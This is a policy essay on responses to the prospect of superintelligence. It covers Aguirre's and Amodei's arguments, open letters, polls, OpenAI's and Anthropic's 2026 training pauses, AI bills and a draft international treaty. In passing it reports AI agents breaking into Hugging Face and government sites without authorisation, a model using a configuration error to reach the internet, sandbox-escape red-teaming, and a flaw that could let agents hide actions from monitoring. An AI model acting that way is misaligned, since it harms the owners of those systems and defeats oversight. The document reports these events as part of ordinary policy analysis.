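*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives one of the fullest cases for not building AGI. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks a system with one or two of these properties can remain a tool, but one with all three, at or above the level of the most capable people, could replace people altogether. He calls its more advanced descendants a potential "replacement species".

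Aguirre argues that companies and countries want AGI because they expect it to give them power, but that the AGI would end up with the power instead. Much of his case would hold even if researchers learned to make AI do what its owners wanted, because a few companies could still come to control most of the economy, and a rival country might start a war to avoid being dominated. He also thinks people could get most of the cures and scientific discoveries from AI tools without building AGI.

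To prevent AGI, Aguirre wants governments to record how much computing power developers use and to put hard caps on it, both for training and for running models. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence, while makers of more limited systems would have some legal protection. The most capable systems would also need guarantees of safety before anyone built them. He would allow humanity to build more independent systems later, if it understood them well enough and deliberately chose to.

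The weakest part of Aguirre's argument is the claim that superhuman general AI would be "inherently uncontrollable". He asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict, which is a good question, but it doesn't prove that they will never understand it. His dividing line also has a practical problem, because customers pay extra for autonomy and the line would divide a growing business. Still, liability has an advantage over a simple ban, since it would make companies pay for the danger of autonomy without requiring an official to say exactly where the danger began.

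Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the case for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says developers can make the risk very small with the right choices.

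Amodei thinks a careful company can also improve its competitors' practices. When people take a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are so large, but he wants developers to slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

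Amodei is surely right that the risk isn't fixed. AI developers can choose how to train and test their systems, whereas Compton's colleagues could not change whether the atmosphere would burn. But this argument supports building such systems only if careful developers can get the risk low enough, and it leaves that judgment largely to people whose company depends on the answer. Amodei's promise to stop would be more convincing if he said what evidence would make him stop and let someone else judge it. He does want legislation requiring outside testing, which would partly meet this objection.

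### Would a rethink be more likely this time?

Mirror bacteria are probably the closest earlier case, because they too could kill the people who made them. Scientists who had wanted to build a mirror cell changed their minds before anyone succeeded, and their reasons had little to do with self-sacrifice. A similar change is possible for superintelligence. Leaders who care nothing for foreigners, or even for most of their own citizens, still have a reason to avoid a machine that might overthrow them. Voters who find extinction hard to believe in could still fear losing control of their own lives, and they don't need to understand the technology to do so.

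Biologists could explain the danger of mirror life in terms of how immune systems work, and sceptical colleagues could check the explanation, whereas AI experts study the same systems and reach opposite conclusions about the danger. The biologists also had no product to sell, while AI companies earn more with each step towards superintelligence. A politician who wants to live longer may find the promise of medical cures from AI more persuasive than a danger that nobody can measure.

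Accidents did much to turn people against nuclear power. With superintelligence, that may happen too late, because the accident that convinced everyone might be irreversible. Any useful warning would have to come from a weaker system, and people who doubted the danger could then correctly say that this system had been brought under control.

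## Has the prospect of superintelligence changed what people do?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. The models were far short of superintelligence, but people responded to the warning. By the end of November OpenAI had paused some of its training twice, Anthropic had postponed its next model, and the British prime minister had called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

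The response has included both public statements and actions that required sacrifice or effort. The actions are better evidence that people have changed their minds, because a company that delays a product gives up sales and a government that passes a binding limit has to enforce it, while someone who signs a statement gives up nothing and can change their mind later.

### Letters and statements

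On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the laboratories wouldn't stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

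No government imposed a moratorium, and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the signatories wanted, but by its own account it had no GPT-5 training run to cancel.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. They called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Scher et al.). That October President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above $10^{26}$ operations. The order was binding, but it didn't limit what anyone could train, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

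The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, was much more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed. Miotti names supporters as far apart politically as Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but they did not sign this statement, and they were among the few people who would have had to give something up under the prohibition.

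In July 2026, people with more to lose signed a weaker statement. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could stop itself. This criticism is fair to the industry as a whole, but less fair to any one company. A report discussed by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should stop together and let others verify that they have.

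### What the polls measure

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data cites that poll in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them.

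These questions don't measure support for a ban on superintelligence. Someone worried about job losses may think AI is developing too fast and have no opinion about superintelligence. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are very concerned and somewhat concerned, and it is easy to be somewhat concerned about any disaster an interviewer mentions.

A more relevant survey, conducted by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its 64% combines people who want proof first with people who would never accept the technology. Still, the gap is so wide that different wording probably wouldn't reverse it.

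Voters can hold an opinion without giving it much priority, and politicians have little to fear from a worry that doesn't change votes. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering them a list, and in 2025 very few named AI. That may have changed since the incidents of 2026, but people answering the questions above didn't have to choose between AI and, say, the cost of living.

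People have also kept using AI. AP-NORC found that 21% of adults had used it, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November elections. People can use AI and still want limits on it, just as drivers can want speed limits, but as customers they are putting little pressure on the companies to stop.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, in which it gave both the break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities as reasons for slowing down.

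OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

The new safeguards require computing power on an ongoing basis. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The pause had less effect on products. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

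The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

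On 28 September OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. By 17 November, Epoch AI was already comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best model.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not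 verified the fixes.

Outsiders had reason to wonder how much developers gave up by pausing. Some internet users cited by 刘 suspected that "safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed chips to serve existing customers.

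But OpenAI was under pressure to grow. Its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic earned far more. OpenAI was falling behind its main rival and had a strong reason to keep going, so even short pauses probably involved some sacrifice.

Worry about superintelligence wasn't the main reason for either pause. OpenAI's models had broken into other people's computers, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The break-ins wronged the computers' owners and could get OpenAI sued, so it would have had good reason to stop even if nobody there had worried about superintelligence.

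In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said laboratories might need to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. By early December, the companies had not announced one.

### Anthropic's delay

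In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks, as Miotti recounts. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of development together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, which it could carry out alone.

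On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei announced steps that required greater sacrifice from Anthropic. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and would wait longer if necessary. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to other work, including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

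As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company had paused model launches as well. The pause covers the general release of new frontier models and lasts until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

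Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay, although Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins by its own models that summer. If so, the delay is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses are. He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay did not seem to alarm investors. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved the price.

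Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November without the pause. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a real sacrifice. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. The last two points are reasonable grounds for believing Amodei, but the independent evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic are better placed to check than anyone on a forum.

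### Why six weeks becomes three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a week would be small compared with the six weeks involved in the decision.

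The effect is so small mainly because research continues. Anthropic's staff can still look for better training methods, improve existing models and prepare for the January run, which may then go better than a November run would have. The company loses only the extra progress that the new model would have contributed during those six weeks. As an illustration, suppose that having the model earlier would have made research 6% faster over the 42 days. The company would then lose

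$$42 \times 0.06 \approx 2.5 \text{ days}$$

This shows how a long delay to one part of the work can have little effect on the whole, although Lifland's forecast works differently, by simulating the entire course of AI research.

Waiting periods do more because they slow the process by which each model helps build the next. Lifland and colleagues estimate that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and the larger ones depend on the rule covering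 every improvement in a model.

Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

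*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the more basic objection that Anthropic, by leading the field, gives other companies a reason to race towards superintelligence. Anthropic tries to lead so that those companies will copy its safety practices. Amodei thinks its record justifies the trade-off, but that is hard to check without knowing what its competitors would have done if Anthropic had not existed.

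### An offer to accept a limit

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In an earlier policy document, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

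Companies would need something to measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of $N$ places, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, and people can calculate it without agreeing on what counts as intelligence.

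Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that a company could easily game it, for example by deliberately making its model do badly on the agreed text. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

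These are serious problems with the measure, but they don't refute the idea of an agreed limit. Two competing companies had at least begun to discuss in public what each might accept if the other did too. Neither had given anything up under the proposal, and nobody had said who would inspect them or what would happen if one broke the limit.

### Bills, laws and declarations

No country has a law that forbids building superintelligence. On 8 September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain would ban it. Neither had become law by early December.

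Three other American proposals would regulate advanced AI more broadly. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer, a news site on AI policy, explains in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Their demands on companies differ, and the SAFE AI Act comes closest to slowing development directly. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm outsiders, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

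| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do or does |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK bills on superintelligence | Not law | Ban it |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill | Create a regulator, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Bill | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
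| California's SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Law since August 2024 | Makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Paris Call | Voluntary declaration | Promises outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal | Would cover human oversight, disclosure and independent checks |

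The American bills also have little time, because any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Only one Republican had backed the SAFE AI Act.

The US government has already used existing law to restrict AI models. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using both models, and Miotti says this forced Anthropic to disable them. These controls were much stronger than a declaration, but they were meant to keep a cyberweapon from foreign users. They did not stop Anthropic from developing better models, and by November the company was selling Fable 5.2.

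President Trump's position has shifted several times. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said he could accept guardrails, but on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He has done a little more than his harshest remarks suggest, but neither a hotline nor a task force limits what anyone builds.

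Other governments have mostly issued declarations. On 9 November, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

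At the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Five weeks before that deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and he called for agreement within another year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026).

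On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants to pursue the compact when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so his proposal responds to the prospect of superintelligence more directly than most. But according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), he has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. That order gives Britain a reason to delay its own law while it waits for countries that may never agree.

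### How a treaty might work

The most detailed plan for stopping superintelligence is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but both countries could also gather their own evidence, because neither would trust the other's word.

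Intelligence agencies and police would first look for the chips by tracing sales and power use. Owners would have to report their chips and move any large collection to a monitored site, and governments would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would later try to build in tamper-resistant devices that could detect whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one.

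The agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips fits its two thresholds for training (approval above $10^{22}$ operations, a ban above $10^{24}$) fairly well. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run might make use of half of that. Sixteen chips would therefore need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

to reach the ban, or about four years. They could pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, so a small group could train a modest model without approval, but it could not easily train a forbidden one. A secret site with 1,000 chips is more worrying. It could reach $10^{24}$ operations in a little over three weeks, and satellites would probably miss it.

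The limits on research would make it harder to get around the limits on training. Governments would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training models across scattered ordinary computers. They would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If someone still tried to build a superintelligence, members would disrupt the project.

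Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might reach superintelligence quickly. They propose introducing the agreement in stages.

Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement has several drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might reveal secrets. The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, since a state that can monitor every large computer and question researchers about their work might use those powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater danger of tyranny. Whether a reader agrees depends on how likely they think it is that a few people will control a superintelligence, and those who doubt that anyone will build one soon have little reason to accept such powers.

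The ban on research is probably the hardest part to defend. Biologists who accepted limits on gene splicing could still publish nearly everything they learned, while much AI research consists of mathematics and software that people can write at home. A ban broad enough to cover every dangerous idea would also stop useful work in statistics and computer science. Without a ban, though, better methods would gradually make the limit on training useless.

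Finding willing governments is the more immediate difficulty. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. A month later, NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quoted Jeremie Harris, an analyst known for distrusting China, who said it was starting to feel as if a treaty "is going to have to be on the table". The hotline, which the two governments use to report accidents to each other, followed in September. It is still a long way from inspecting each other's data centres, but it gives them something to build on.

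Other treaty advocates ask for somewhat different things. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes a scenario called "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety work. Miotti, in an appeal published in the magazine Persuasion on 24 June 2026, calls for an outright prohibition, starting with an American one, which countries would enforce abroad with sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence.

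### Has anything gone beyond delay?

The companies have gone as far as delay on the scale from no effect to no development. They have also changed methods and limited use. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count as a case of no deployment, because the company soon offered a better version. Superintelligence has not been built, but nobody is known to have been able to build it and declined.

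The biologists' moratorium of 1974 went further, because laboratories generally seem to have observed it for about seven months. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks. Each covered only part of one company's work, while its competitors carried on. Together they come to less than half of the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted from everyone.

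In 2023, though, no leading company would announce even a short pause. By the end of 2026, two had done so while competing for customers and investors. They have also learned how to carry out a pause. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company that has rehearsed a pause can't claim that pausing is impossible, although it can still say it won't pause for long unless others do.

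Meanwhile, AI development has sped up. A few weeks before Amodei announced the delay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, Anthropic could slow down by a third and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025.
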